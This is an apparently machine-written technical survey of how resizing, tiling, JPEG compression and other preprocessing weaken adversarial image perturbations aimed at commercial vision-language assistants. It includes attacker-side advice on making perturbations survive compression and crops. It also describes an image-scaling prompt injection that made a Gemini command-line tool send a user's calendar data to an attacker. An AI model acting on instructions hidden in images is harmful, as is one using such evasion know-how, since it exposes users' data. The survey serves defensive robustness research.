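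*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) reports that enlarging images from 330 to 331 pixels square was enough to destroy the transferability of perturbations from both single-step and iterative attacks on image classifiers. The way linear interpolation places the new pixels helps to explain this. They line up with the old pixels at the left edge, fall halfway between two old pixels in the middle, and line up again at the right edge, one pixel further along. In the middle of the image, each new pixel is an average of neighbouring old pixels, which removes the perturbation's finest detail. Near the right edge, the perturbation keeps its shape but shifts by about one pixel.

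### Cropping, padding and the patch grid

Cropping deletes some pixels and leaves the others unchanged. Cropping an image from 256×256 to 224×224 pixels, a common step for classifiers, removes 23% of its pixels. If the perturbation is spread evenly, its root-mean-square size stays the same and signal survival is 1. But the sum Σ hⱼrⱼ, which gives the perturbation's effect on the target's score, has 23% fewer terms.

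If an attack doesn't account for cropping, part of its perturbation falls on pixels that never reach the model. In Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, such attacks needed perturbations 8% to 16% larger than attacks that accounted for it. Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels per side would explain an increase of about 14%, since 256/224 is 1.14.

Padding removes no part of the image, but it can change how much the image shrinks. Suppose a service has to fit a 3000 × 2000 photograph into a fixed input of 896 × 896 pixels. If it first crops the photograph to 2000 × 2000, it loses a third of the pixels and shrinks the rest by a factor of 2.2. If it pads the photograph to 3000 × 3000 instead, it shrinks the whole picture by a factor of 3.3. The shortest wave that can survive has a period of 4.5 original pixels after cropping and 6.7 after padding. If the service squeezes the whole photograph into the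 square without padding, the limit is 6.7 pixels horizontally and 4.5 vertically.

Both operations can also move the picture relative to the encoder's patch grid. A centred crop from 256 to 224 pixels takes 16 pixels off each side. With 16-pixel patches, the picture moves by one patch, so the same pixels stay together. With 14-pixel patches, the grid is two pixels out of line, which regroups the pixels throughout the image. Claude's service avoids this shift when it pads an image because it adds pixels only at the bottom and right.

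Small shifts matter because the encoder multiplies each colour value by a learned weight that depends on the pixel's position within its patch, then adds up the products. The weights are the same for every patch. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, 15 of every 16 columns stay in their old patch, but every perturbation value is multiplied by the weight previously applied to the pixel on its right.

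If a wave of frequency f exactly matched the weights, shifting it by s pixels multiplies its effect by cos(2πfs). After a one-pixel shift, a wave with a period of 32 pixels keeps 98% of its effect, and one with a period of 8 keeps 71%. A wave with a period of 4 loses all of its effect, and one with a period of 2 pushes the score in the wrong direction. The shift removes no pixels, and signal survival is still 1 in all four cases.

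Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested DeiT, an image classifier that divides 224×224-pixel images into 16×16-pixel patches. They replaced one of an image's 196 patches with noise optimised to cause a wrong answer, then moved the noise and checked whether it still caused one.

| Position of the noise | DeiT-small fooled | DeiT-tiny fooled |
|---|---|---|
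| Original position | 61.5% | 63.3% |
| Moved 1 pixel along one axis | 0.27% | 2.54% |
| Moved 16 pixels along the same axis | 8.43% | 29.15% |

Noise shifted by a full patch remained many times more effective than noise shifted by a single pixel, even though it was further from its original position. Alignment with the patch grid explains this better than distance does. Shifted noise rarely fooled ResNet50, a classifier without a patch grid, whether the shift was 1 pixel (0.06%) or 16 pixels (0.31%).

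These figures probably overstate how much a small shift weakens an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Gu and colleagues optimised their noise for one exact position. It was also visible, could take any colour value and occupied a single patch, whereas the perturbations in transfer attacks are faint, cover the whole image and often contain patterns that vary gradually across many pixels. A one-pixel shift barely affects those patterns.

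Much of the effect returns when the attacker optimises the noise for an unaligned position from the start. When Gu and colleagues placed the noise at random positions, where it could overlap several patches, it fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images, compared with 61.5% for aligned noise. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) centred the noise on the corners where four patches meet. Aligned noise pushed DeiT-small much further towards a wrong answer, but accuracy fell to 0% with either placement. An unexpected shift therefore weakens an attack much more than an unaligned position that the attacker knows about.

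Models can also be sensitive to the grid when images are clean. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) tested models on unperturbed images, using shifts and rotations chosen to cause errors. Models with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy than comparable ResNets, while those with 16-pixel patches mostly held up as well as the ResNets. The model in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), designed to reduce aliasing inside the network, handled small crops and shifts of a fraction of a pixel better than standard vision transformers. Hu and colleagues found periodic drops in the performance of commercial GPT and Claude models when a regular pattern in the image lined up with the patches.

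### One perturbation in several tiles

In a tiled design, the encoder may receive the same part of a picture twice, once in a reduced overview and once in a detailed tile. *Xuanwu* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in a model for screening online content. The system selects the grid that best fits the image's shape, cuts the image into up to 12 tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and adds an overview of the whole picture. Each tile produces 256 vectors for the language model.

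A 3000 × 2000 photograph has the same proportions as a 3 × 2 grid of 448-pixel square tiles, so the system would first shrink it to 1344 × 896 pixels. The shortest wave that can survive this step has a period of 4.5 original pixels. If the overview is also 448 pixels square, the shortest period that can survive there is 13.4 original pixels across the picture and 8.9 down it. A wave that repeats every 8 original pixels across the picture can reach the encoder in the tiles but not in the overview, where it either disappears or turns into a false, coarser wave.

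Tiling also breaks up the perturbation. If an attacker optimised it on the whole image, its effect depended on all the patches influencing one another inside the surrogate model. The deployed encoder processes each of the six tiles separately, and each contains only a sixth of the photograph. A pattern that suggests the attacker's chosen object across the whole image may therefore be unrecognisable in any single tile. Optimising over random crops should help, although different crops can require conflicting changes to the same pixels.

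Tiles may also contain different amounts of the picture. GPT-4o's service covers its 1152 × 768 version of this photograph with 512-pixel tiles. If the tiles start at the top left, the last column contains a strip of the picture only 128 pixels wide, and the bottom row contains a strip 256 pixels high.

It is less clear how the language model responds when the overview and the tiles conflict. In the *Xuanwu* example, the six tiles supply 1,536 vectors, and the overview would add another 256 if the encoder treats it the same way. A perturbation that worked only in the tiles would therefore affect most of the vectors. If it worked only in the overview, it would affect a seventh of them, but the model might give those vectors extra weight when a user asks what the whole picture shows.

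No published experiment appears to have measured tiling's effect directly by giving an open model the same perturbed images with and without tiling. The nearest evidence is about patches and comes from *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026), which tested several multimodal models with AdvDiffVLM, an attack that aims for a particular wrong label. It concludes that dividing an image into fewer, coarser patches can make a model more robust when training data and computing power are limited. That gives little support to the idea that cutting an image into more pieces protects a model. However, the result may not carry over to tiling, because patches in one encoder can influence one another, while separately encoded tiles can't.

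### When resizing produces the hidden content

In an image-scaling attack, resizing creates the harmful image instead of weakening it. The upload looks harmless at full size, but the smaller version shows something else, such as a different picture or a line of text. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), an early description of the attack, uses the example of nearest-neighbour scaling from 4 × 4 pixels to 2 × 2. Only a quarter of the original pixels determine the result, so the rest can show anything. In *Seeing is not believing* (2019), Xiao, Chen and colleagues automated the attack against common scaling algorithms and tested it on several computer vision applications.

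Unlike ordinary adversarial perturbations, image-scaling attacks don't depend on any weakness in the model, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out. The model may read the downscaled image correctly, just as a person would, so the attacker doesn't need a surrogate model.

Second, image-scaling attacks don't keep to a small perturbation budget. They make large changes to a small share of the pixels and rely on people not noticing them in an image much bigger than the resized one. Nearest-neighbour, bilinear and area filters have no negative weights, so if no original pixel changes by more than ε, no resized pixel can either. With these filters, a perturbation limited to ε = 16 can't make resizing turn one picture into another.

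Anti-aliasing makes this far harder. When nearest-neighbour scaling shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel is a copy of one old pixel. An area filter averages 16 old pixels, so changing one of them can move the result by at most 255/16, or about 16. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* therefore concludes that the attacker must alter the source image extensively. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) developed a defence that they say prevents all variants of the attack, and tested it against both adaptive and non-adaptive attackers.

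The attack nevertheless worked on commercial AI systems five years later. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits reports using it to deliver hidden instructions to Google's Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's website and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent service. In the command-line demonstration, the instructions made the tool send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool didn't ask for confirmation, because its configuration automatically approved such actions. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, so its users couldn't see what the model had received.

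An image-scaling attack depends on the details of a particular pipeline, whereas an ordinary perturbation may survive a range of pipelines in weakened form. Trail of Bits had to identify each system's resizing algorithm, and how its software implemented it, before the attack would work. The company advises services to limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them, to show users the image the model will receive, and to require confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. It recommends these measures over simply switching to a less vulnerable filter. GPT-6 Astra's default setting follows the first measure for most photographs, but this offers no protection if an app shrinks the image before sending it.

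## How do compression and format conversion weaken a perturbation?

Resizing uses the same weights whatever the picture shows, but JPEG compression rounds numbers computed from the photograph and the perturbation together. As a result, the same perturbation can survive JPEG compression in one part of a picture and vanish in another.

An image may go through JPEG compression several times before a model processes it. Cameras usually save photographs as JPEGs, so the first compression often happens before the attacker adds the perturbation. The sender may then save the perturbed image as a JPEG, and the app or server may compress it again. If the sender uploads a PNG instead, the app or server may still compress it.

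### How JPEG works

JPEG first converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into a brightness value,

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,

and two colour values, which are proportional to B − Y and R − Y. Most software then halves the resolution of the two colour channels in both directions, because people see fine detail in brightness more clearly than in colour.

Next, JPEG cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values, subtracts 128 from each value and applies the discrete cosine transform. This rewrites the 64 values f(x, y) of a block as 64 coefficients:

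F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16].

The sum runs over all 64 positions in the block, C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. Each coefficient measures how strongly one wave pattern is present. The wave has u half-periods across the block and v half-periods down it, so a wave with u = 4 has a horizontal period of 4 pixels. This step loses no information, because the inverse transform recovers the original values.

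The loss comes from the next step. JPEG divides each coefficient by a number q from a quantisation table and rounds the result. The decoder can only multiply the rounded number by q again:

F′ = q · round(F/q).

With a step of q = 8, for example, a coefficient of 37 becomes 5 × 8 = 40. With a step of 50, a coefficient of 20 becomes 0.

Larger rounding steps save more space, and the standard JPEG table uses them for fine waves. The example tables in the JPEG standard are based on experiments on human vision, according to one of its annexes (ISO/IEC, 1993). Compression can therefore weaken adversarial perturbations, because attackers also want changes that people don't notice, and JPEG discards much of the detail that people are least likely to miss.

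The standard doesn't require these tables. Under CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), a complete JPEG file carries the tables needed to decode it, so different programs can use different steps. The quality setting from 1 to 100 is also a software convention. One version is in *jcparam.c*, a source file in the widely used JPEG library libjpeg-turbo. The library uses the standard tables unchanged at quality 50, halves every entry at its default quality of 75, and sets every entry to 1 at quality 100.

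| Quality | Smallest brightness step | Largest brightness step | Step for the finest wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| 90 | 2 | 24 | 20 |
| 75 | 5 | 61 | 50 |
| 50 | 10 | 121 | 99 |
| 25 | 20 | 242 | 198 |

### Random noise at quality 75

If every pixel in a grey block has the value 128, all 64 coefficients are zero after JPEG subtracts 128. A perturbation might then add 8 to some pixels and subtract 8 from the others at random, changing all three colours of a pixel equally so that the noise affects only brightness.

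The transform preserves the sum of the squared values, so each coefficient of this noise has a standard deviation of 8. The finest wave has a step of 50, so its coefficient rounds to zero unless it exceeds 25 in magnitude. That threshold is more than three standard deviations, and the noise exceeds it in about one block in 560. At the smallest step, 5, a coefficient only has to exceed 2.5.

The table below gives results for five of the 64 waves, assuming the coefficients are normally distributed. The last column shows how much of the noise's effect on the score remains, averaged over many blocks, if the model's sensitivities match the noise.

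| Half-periods across, down | Step | Coefficients that become zero | Effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (the whole block brighter or darker) | 8 | 38% | 100% |
| 2, 0 | 5 | 25% | 100% |
| 3, 3 | 15 | 65% | 99% |
| 7, 0 | 31 | 95% | 47% |
| 7, 7 | 50 | 99.8% | 4% |

In the third row, two thirds of the coefficients round to 0 but almost all the effect remains, because rounding also enlarges some coefficients. With a step of 15, a coefficient of 7 becomes 0 but one of 8 becomes 15, and on average the gains nearly offset the losses. With a step of 50, too few coefficients are large enough to round up and make up for the losses.

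JPEG compression sets about 50 of the block's 64 coefficients to zero. Signal survival, which measures the perturbation's remaining size, is still about 0.85 because the other coefficients are often larger than before. Only about 55% of the effect remains, so the perturbation keeps more of its size than of its original pattern.

Real perturbations aren't random, and one that concentrates its strength in a single wave can survive compression that would remove noise. A fine checkerboard of +8 and −8 has a coefficient of about 52.5 at the finest wave. JPEG rounds this to 50 and sets every other coefficient to zero. The checkerboard survives, but it is now strongest in the middle of each block, at about 12, and almost absent in the corners. A checkerboard of +3 and −3 has a coefficient of about 20, which JPEG rounds to zero, so the pattern disappears completely.

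Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels would erase both the strong and the weak checkerboard, because it reduces them by the same factor. JPEG instead removes a wave only if its strength falls below the threshold for that wave, so a larger perturbation budget can help an attacker more against compression than against resizing.

### Why texture matters

In a photograph, most blocks aren't uniform. If the photograph's own coefficient is X and the perturbation adds D, what remains of the perturbation is

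q · [round((X + D)/q) − round(X/q)].

Suppose the perturbation adds D = 8 to a coefficient X, and the quantization step is 50. If X is 0, as in the grey block, the clean coefficient and the perturbed one, 8, both round to 0, so the perturbation disappears. If X is 20, the clean coefficient rounds to 0 but the perturbed one, 28, rounds to 50, so the perturbation grows from 8 to 50, about six times its original size.

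Suppose the values of X in a heavily textured area, such as grass or hair, are spread evenly between multiples of 50. A change of 8 then crosses a rounding threshold in 16% of blocks and adds 50 in each of those blocks, so the average change is still 8. But the change is now very uneven across blocks, with a root-mean-square of 20. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 784 blocks, so some of this unevenness should cancel out when the model combines the blocks.

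Few photographs have enough fine detail for a faint perturbation to survive compression often at the highest frequencies. Survival should be more common at medium frequencies, where the rounding steps are smaller and textured areas have larger coefficients. Smooth areas such as sky should therefore lose more of a faint, fine perturbation than foliage does.

The exception is a photograph that was already a JPEG with the same quantisation table and has not been resized or shifted since. Its coefficients are already close to multiples of q, so a perturbation must exceed about half a step to have any effect. Smaller perturbations are erased even in grass, as they are in the grey block. Resizing the photograph before computing the perturbation, as Li and colleagues did for M-Attack, moves the coefficients away from those multiples.

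### Perturbations in colour

The perturbation in the grey-block example changed all three colours equally, which helped it survive. If the attacker instead changes red, green and blue independently by ±8, the changes partly cancel in the brightness formula, and the standard deviation of the brightness noise is 5.3. The rest of the perturbation goes into the two colour channels.

JPEG weakens noise in the colour channels much more. The noise starts with a standard deviation of about 5, and averaging 2 × 2 pixels reduces it to about 2.5. In libjpeg-turbo's colour table at quality 75, the quantisation steps range from 9 to 50, and 51 of the 64 are 50. Even at the smallest step, a coefficient has to exceed 4.5 to avoid being rounded to zero, and fewer than one in ten do. JPEG therefore removes nearly all of the colour noise in a smooth area.

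Broad shifts in colour survive compression more easily. Each block in the colour channels covers 16 × 16 pixels of the original image, and a uniform shift of 5 in a colour value across the whole block produces a coefficient of 40, well above the smallest quantization step.

### Rounding and other formats

Attack programs usually compute a perturbation in decimals, but ordinary image files store whole numbers, so saving the image rounds each colour value. Rounding changes each value by at most 0.5, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.29. M-Attack's perturbations at ε = 16 have a root-mean-square size of about 9, so the rounding error is about 3% as large. Rounding can erase a perturbation completely only if every change is smaller than 0.5, which is far below the budgets these attacks use.

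Rounding can matter more after resizing. An anti-aliased filter might reduce a wave's height from 8 levels to 0.4. If the surrounding area has a uniform whole-number value, rounding then deletes the wave. In a more varied area, the wave changes some rounded pixel values by a full level and leaves the rest unchanged, so it survives on average, as it does in textured JPEG blocks.

Bit-depth reduction applies the same rounding, but deliberately more coarsely. Reducing each colour channel to 3 bits leaves eight possible values, about 36 levels apart. A change of 8 levels moves roughly 22% of evenly spread values across a rounding threshold, and each of those changes by about 36 levels.

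Researchers have measured the effects of JPEG, bit-depth reduction and JPEG 2000, a later format that uses waves of several sizes and doesn't rely on 8 × 8 blocks. For the following conversions, the expected effects come from how the formats work, not from attack tests:

- PNG and lossless WebP preserve every colour value, so saving a finished 8-bit image in these formats should do no harm.
- Lossy WebP and HEIC predict each block from its neighbours, transform the difference and round the coefficients. They should also remove faint, fine patterns, but with thresholds different from JPEG's.
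- A GIF frame normally holds at most 256 colours. Converting a photograph to GIF moves many pixels to the nearest available colour, which should disrupt a faint perturbation severely.
- Converting between colour profiles, which define the exact colour that each set of numbers represents, adjusts each pixel separately. A change of 8 might become 7 or 9, and some of it might move from one colour channel to another, but the spatial pattern should survive.

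The effect of transparency on a perturbation depends on how the service handles it. If a pixel has opacity α and the service places it on a background b, its value v becomes αv + (1 − α)b. Any perturbation of v is therefore multiplied by α, which leaves it unchanged in a fully opaque image. If the service discards the opacity values instead, the model may receive colours that were invisible to the person viewing the file. An attacker could use this to hide one picture behind another, much as image-scaling attacks do.

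Compressing an image a second time with the same table and block positions should change little, because the coefficients are already near multiples of their steps. Changing the quality setting moves the rounding thresholds, cropping by a number of pixels that isn't a multiple of 8 shifts the blocks, and resizing changes the waves. Each of these changes can weaken the perturbation again, so a picture that passes through several apps may lose much more of it than one saved several times by the same program.

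### The early tests of JPEG as a defence

Researchers hoped JPEG compression might protect image classifiers because it removes fine detail. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested this in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, using OverFeat, a classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object. They computed single-step perturbations directly on the model, then compressed the images at quality 75. OverFeat classified 58% of the clean images correctly.

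| ε | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after the attack and JPEG | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

JPEG undid most of the damage from the smallest perturbation but little of the damage from the largest. The rounding thresholds probably explain this. Random brightness noise of ±1 gives coefficients with a standard deviation of 1, while the lowest threshold at quality 75 is 2.5. At ε = 10, many coefficients exceed the lower thresholds. Current attacks on assistants typically use ε = 8 or 16, so they are closer to the bottom row than the top.

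Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have helped. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each perturbed image, shuffled them among the pixel positions and added them back. At ε = 1, the shuffled changes lowered accuracy from 23% to 7%, whereas JPEG compression had raised it to 48%. The benefit therefore depended on where JPEG made its changes, not just on their size.

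*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that both formats raised accuracy on images perturbed by an early single-step attack and its iterative version. JPEG 2000 did better, especially at higher compression. The paper similarly attributes most of the gain to the loss of fine detail. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) found that perturbations spread over all frequencies withstood a wide range of JPEG settings. Those perturbations were meant to spoil a model's training, so the result supports this explanation only indirectly.

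Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested JPEG compression at quality 75, reduction to 3-bit colour, and three more elaborate transformations. The attacker had full access to the target classifier, ResNet-50, but didn't know that its operator would transform the images. All five reduced the attack's effect, and they worked much better when the researchers retrained the classifier on transformed images.

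However, the retrained classifiers had an advantage because the attacker had computed the perturbations on the original classifier. When Guo and colleagues computed new perturbations on the retrained classifiers, JPEG and bit-depth reduction were weak defences, even though the attacker still did not account for the transformation. The paper's main claim, that its best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks in one setting and 90% in another, refers to methods other than these two.

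### What changes when the attacker expects compression

These tests overstated the protection because the attacker had no reason to avoid the waves that JPEG removes. An attacker who expects compression can put more of the budget into waves that JPEG rounds in small steps, and can check which changes survive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that such an attacker could bypass all five transformations, using an approximation for JPEG because rounding has no useful gradient.

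Stronger compression restores some protection but makes the classifier less accurate on clean images. *Feature Distillation* (2018) tested JPEG against an adaptive attack on Inception v3. At quality 75, the classifier got none of the perturbed images right. At quality 10, it got 45% right, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 78% to 61%. The paper's explanation is that the attack had put a large perturbation into the lowest frequencies. Removing it requires very large quantization steps at those frequencies, and scaling up the whole quantization table to get them destroys the finer detail that the classifier needs.

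*Feature Distillation* proposes a version of JPEG redesigned for neural networks. A later paper, *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020), reports that after 50 rounds of an adaptive attack, accuracy was about 40% with this version and below 5% with ordinary JPEG or bit-depth reduction. The difference may partly reflect the attack's method, which assumes that the transformation leaves the image nearly unchanged and becomes less effective when that assumption is poor.

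Adapting an attack to compression doesn't always restore its full success rate. *DRIFT* (2026) attacked models that control robots, using a patch of altered pixels instead of a faint perturbation across the whole image. JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced the attack's success rate to 2%. When the attacker included compression in the optimisation, the rate rose to 28.7%, still well below the rate without JPEG. Non-adaptive attacks can also survive JPEG on current assistants and similar models. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 34% to 43% for M-Attack after JPEG on four models.

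The order of compression and attack also matters, since most photographs are already JPEGs before an attacker alters them. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, tested both orders on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs. Compressing the images after a single-step attack raised accuracy from 23% to 46%. When they compressed the images before the attack, accuracy was 8.5%. They argue that compression moves a clean image closer to the point where the classifier changes its answer, so the same perturbation does more harm.

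The size of that second effect is doubtful, because one of the paper's tables lists accuracy under attack on uncompressed images as 10%, not 23%. That would reduce the extra harm from about 15 percentage points to less than 2. The order of compression and attack still matters for interpreting a test, because compressing an image before the attack can't remove a perturbation that hasn't been added yet.

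Some researchers use perturbations to protect pictures, for example from face recognition. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes routine compression from deliberate attempts to remove the perturbation, and finds that most protections have been tested only against fixed or weakly adaptive opponents. The person who posts a protected picture can't recompute the perturbation afterwards, while an opponent can keep trying new ways to remove it. An attacker who uploads images to an assistant has more freedom, because a failed upload has few consequences and the next image can carry a different perturbation.

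## How much attack success remains in measured tests?

In tests on commercial assistants, JPEG compression has usually removed only a small part of a transfer attack's success. Heavier image cleaning removes more. For one attack on models that click on screenshots, JPEG or a simple blur removed most of the success. All of these studies used a perturbation budget of ε = 16, and none adapted the attack to the preprocessing.

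### JPEG on three commercial assistants

Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2, a successor to M-Attack that averages over several random crops of the image at each step. They computed the perturbations on four open CLIP encoders, compressed the finished images at quality 75 and sent them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. Their standard test set has 100 image pairs, each with a photograph to perturb and a goal image. The compression test probably used the same set.

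The success rates without compression come from a separate table, which lists "Claude 3.7-extended" and "Gemini 2.5-Pro" where the JPEG table lists "Claude 3.7" and "Gemini 2.5". The names probably refer to the same models, because the paper's list of tested systems includes only one version of each. Both tables use GPT-4o as the judge and count a similarity score above 0.3 as a success.

| Target model | ASR without added JPEG | ASR with added JPEG | Attack survival |
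|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.7 | 67% | 68% | 1.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 97% | 82% | 0.85 |

With 100 images, the changes on GPT-4o and Claude are well within the noise, but the 15-point loss on Gemini is unlikely to be due to chance.

When GPT-4o's description had to match every keyword for the goal image, compression cut the attack's success rate from 40% to 20%. Attack survival was therefore 0.5 on this stricter measure, compared with 0.98 on the looser one. Compression seems to have kept the general subject of the false description but removed some of its details. The strict rates for Claude and Gemini were already low and changed little, from 11% to 9% and from 22% to 18%.

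Zhao and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that M-Attack-V2 stays strong under JPEG while earlier attacks degrade substantially. The original M-Attack fell from 83% to 76% on Gemini, an attack survival of 0.92, which is slightly better than M-Attack-V2's 0.85. SSA-CWA, an older attack, scored 8% before compression, too low to fall much, and 9% after it.

AnyAttack's success rate on Gemini fell from 34% to 5% after compression. But it was also 5% without compression when the perturbed images were satellite photos or chest X-rays, so the 34% may be an unreliable baseline.

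### Diffusion purification

Zhao and colleagues also tested DiffPure, a defence that adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The hope is that the perturbation disappears along with the noise. After t steps of adding noise, the image is

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · z,

where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, aₜ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as t grows, and colour values run from −1 to 1.

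The researchers used t = 25 and t = 75. If these are steps on the common 1,000-step schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 12 colour levels at t = 25 and about 31 at t = 75, on the 0 to 255 scale. M-Attack-V2's perturbations have a root-mean-square size of about 11, so the weaker setting would add noise about as large as the perturbation, and the stronger one nearly three times as much. The diffusion model can't easily separate the noise from the perturbation, so it replaces both with detail typical of photographs.

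| Target model | No purification | t = 25 | Attack survival | t = 75 | Attack survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 72% | 0.73 | 7% | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 | 67% | 20% | 0.30 | 6% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 97% | 56% | 0.58 | 8% | 0.08 |

The stronger setting may have removed the attack almost completely. Its success rate of 6% to 8% is close to that of two weak attacks, SSA-CWA and AnyAttack, which scored between 3% and 7% on the same models at t = 75. Some of these successes may come from pairs in which the photograph already resembled the goal image enough to meet the judge's criteria.

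Zhao and colleagues describe purification at this strength as approaching image regeneration. A service that applied it to every upload would probably damage small print and other fine detail that users ask about. Their comparison doesn't include how well the assistants described unperturbed photographs after purification. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't list purification among the steps they document.

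### Six defences on newer models

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran a wider test in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, comparing three transfer attacks: M-Attack-V2; MPCAttack, which combines features from several kinds of model; and their own IAU-FOA, which matches both the whole images and small regions of them. All three used the same five surrogates and 224 × 224 pixel photographs.

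The targets were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 100 image pairs for each. Jia and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the similarity score was at least 0.5, a stricter threshold than the 0.3 that Zhao and colleagues used.

Two of the six defences were JPEG at quality 75 and bit-depth reduction to 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values per colour. The others were:

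- Median filtering, which replaces each colour value with the middle value in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood.
- Total-variation minimisation, which looks for a similar image with smaller differences between neighbouring pixels.
- ComDefend, a pair of neural networks that compress an image and rebuild it.
- DISCO, a neural network that predicts clean colour values from the surrounding part of the image.

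The table gives the mean ASR over the six models, with attack survival in brackets.

| Added step | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG | 55.7% (0.87) | 64.0% (0.93) | 80.3% (0.94) |
| 4-bit colour | 50.8% (0.80) | 60.5% (0.88) | 77.8% (0.91) |
| Total-variation minimisation | 49.5% (0.78) | 56.7% (0.82) | 73.7% (0.86) |
| ComDefend | 37.0% (0.58) | 39.3% (0.57) | 61.8% (0.72) |
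| Median filter | 34.3% (0.54) | 38.2% (0.55) | 60.5% (0.71) |
| DISCO | 29.7% (0.47) | 38.2% (0.55) | 58.7% (0.69) |

JPEG again reduced attack success the least. The median filter, which takes a few lines of code, was about as effective as the two neural networks.

A small calculation suggests why the median filter does more damage than JPEG. Suppose a perturbation has moved each pixel's brightness in a grey area by +8 or −8 at random. The filter replaces each pixel's shift with the median of nine shifts, its own and its eight neighbours', which is whichever of +8 and −8 is more common. A pixel's own sign decides the majority only when its neighbours split four to four, which happens in 70 of 256 cases. On average, about 27% of the perturbation's effect remains, compared with about 55% after JPEG at quality 75. Signal survival is still 1 because every pixel remains 8 levels away from grey.

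The same kind of estimate works less well for 4-bit colour, which weakened the attack slightly more than JPEG did in the test. The estimate predicts that it would weaken the attack less, because coarse rounding preserves a perturbation on average in textured areas.

These rates are not comparable with the paper's main results, which come from a larger set of 1,000 image pairs. On that set, the mean ASR without defences was 53.7% for M-Attack-V2, 58.9% for MPCAttack and 75.0% for IAU-FOA. Comparing IAU-FOA's 80.3% after JPEG with that 75.0% would make it look as if compression had helped the attack.

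All three attacks scored about ten points higher on the smaller set. Jia and colleagues also chose IAU-FOA's settings using 100-pair tests, which could have inflated its results. But the other two attacks dropped about as much on the larger set, which suggests the tuning had little effect.

The averages over six models may also hide large differences between models. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, JPEG compression did not reduce M-Attack-V2's success rate on Claude but reduced it by 15 points on Gemini. If the newer models differ as much, a mean loss of eight points could come mostly from one company's systems.

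### Why stronger attacks appear to survive better

IAU-FOA has the highest attack survival in every row of the table. It also starts from the highest success rate, and that alone can raise attack survival.

Suppose each perturbed image has a certain strength, and the attack works when the strength is above zero. Suppose also that the strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of m. Then

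ASR = Φ(m),

where Φ(m) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below m. IAU-FOA's 85.5% corresponds to m = 1.06, and M-Attack-V2's 63.8% to m = 0.35.

If preprocessing lowers the strength of every image by 0.8, the success rate falls to 60% for IAU-FOA and 33% for M-Attack-V2. Attack survival is 0.70 for IAU-FOA and 0.51 for M-Attack-V2. M-Attack-V2 has lower survival because more of its images were close to failing before the preprocessing.

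Working backwards from the measured rates gives the strength that each defence removed:

| Added step | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 4-bit colour | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Total-variation minimisation | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| ComDefend | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Median filter | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| DISCO | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Each defence weakened all three attacks by about the same amount, so IAU-FOA's advantage under preprocessing probably comes from being a stronger attack in general, not from perturbations that withstand preprocessing better. This estimate is rough because it assumes a bell curve and uses rates averaged over six different models.

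There is no sign that purification at t = 25 worked better on Claude 3.7 than on GPT-4o, even though attack survival was far lower on Claude (0.30 versus 0.73). By the same calculation, purification reduced the attack's strength by about 1.3 on Claude and 1.7 on both GPT-4o and Gemini. Survival was lower on Claude because the attack was already weaker there before purification. The GPT-4o figure is especially uncertain because its 99% success rate before purification rests on a single failure in 100 images.

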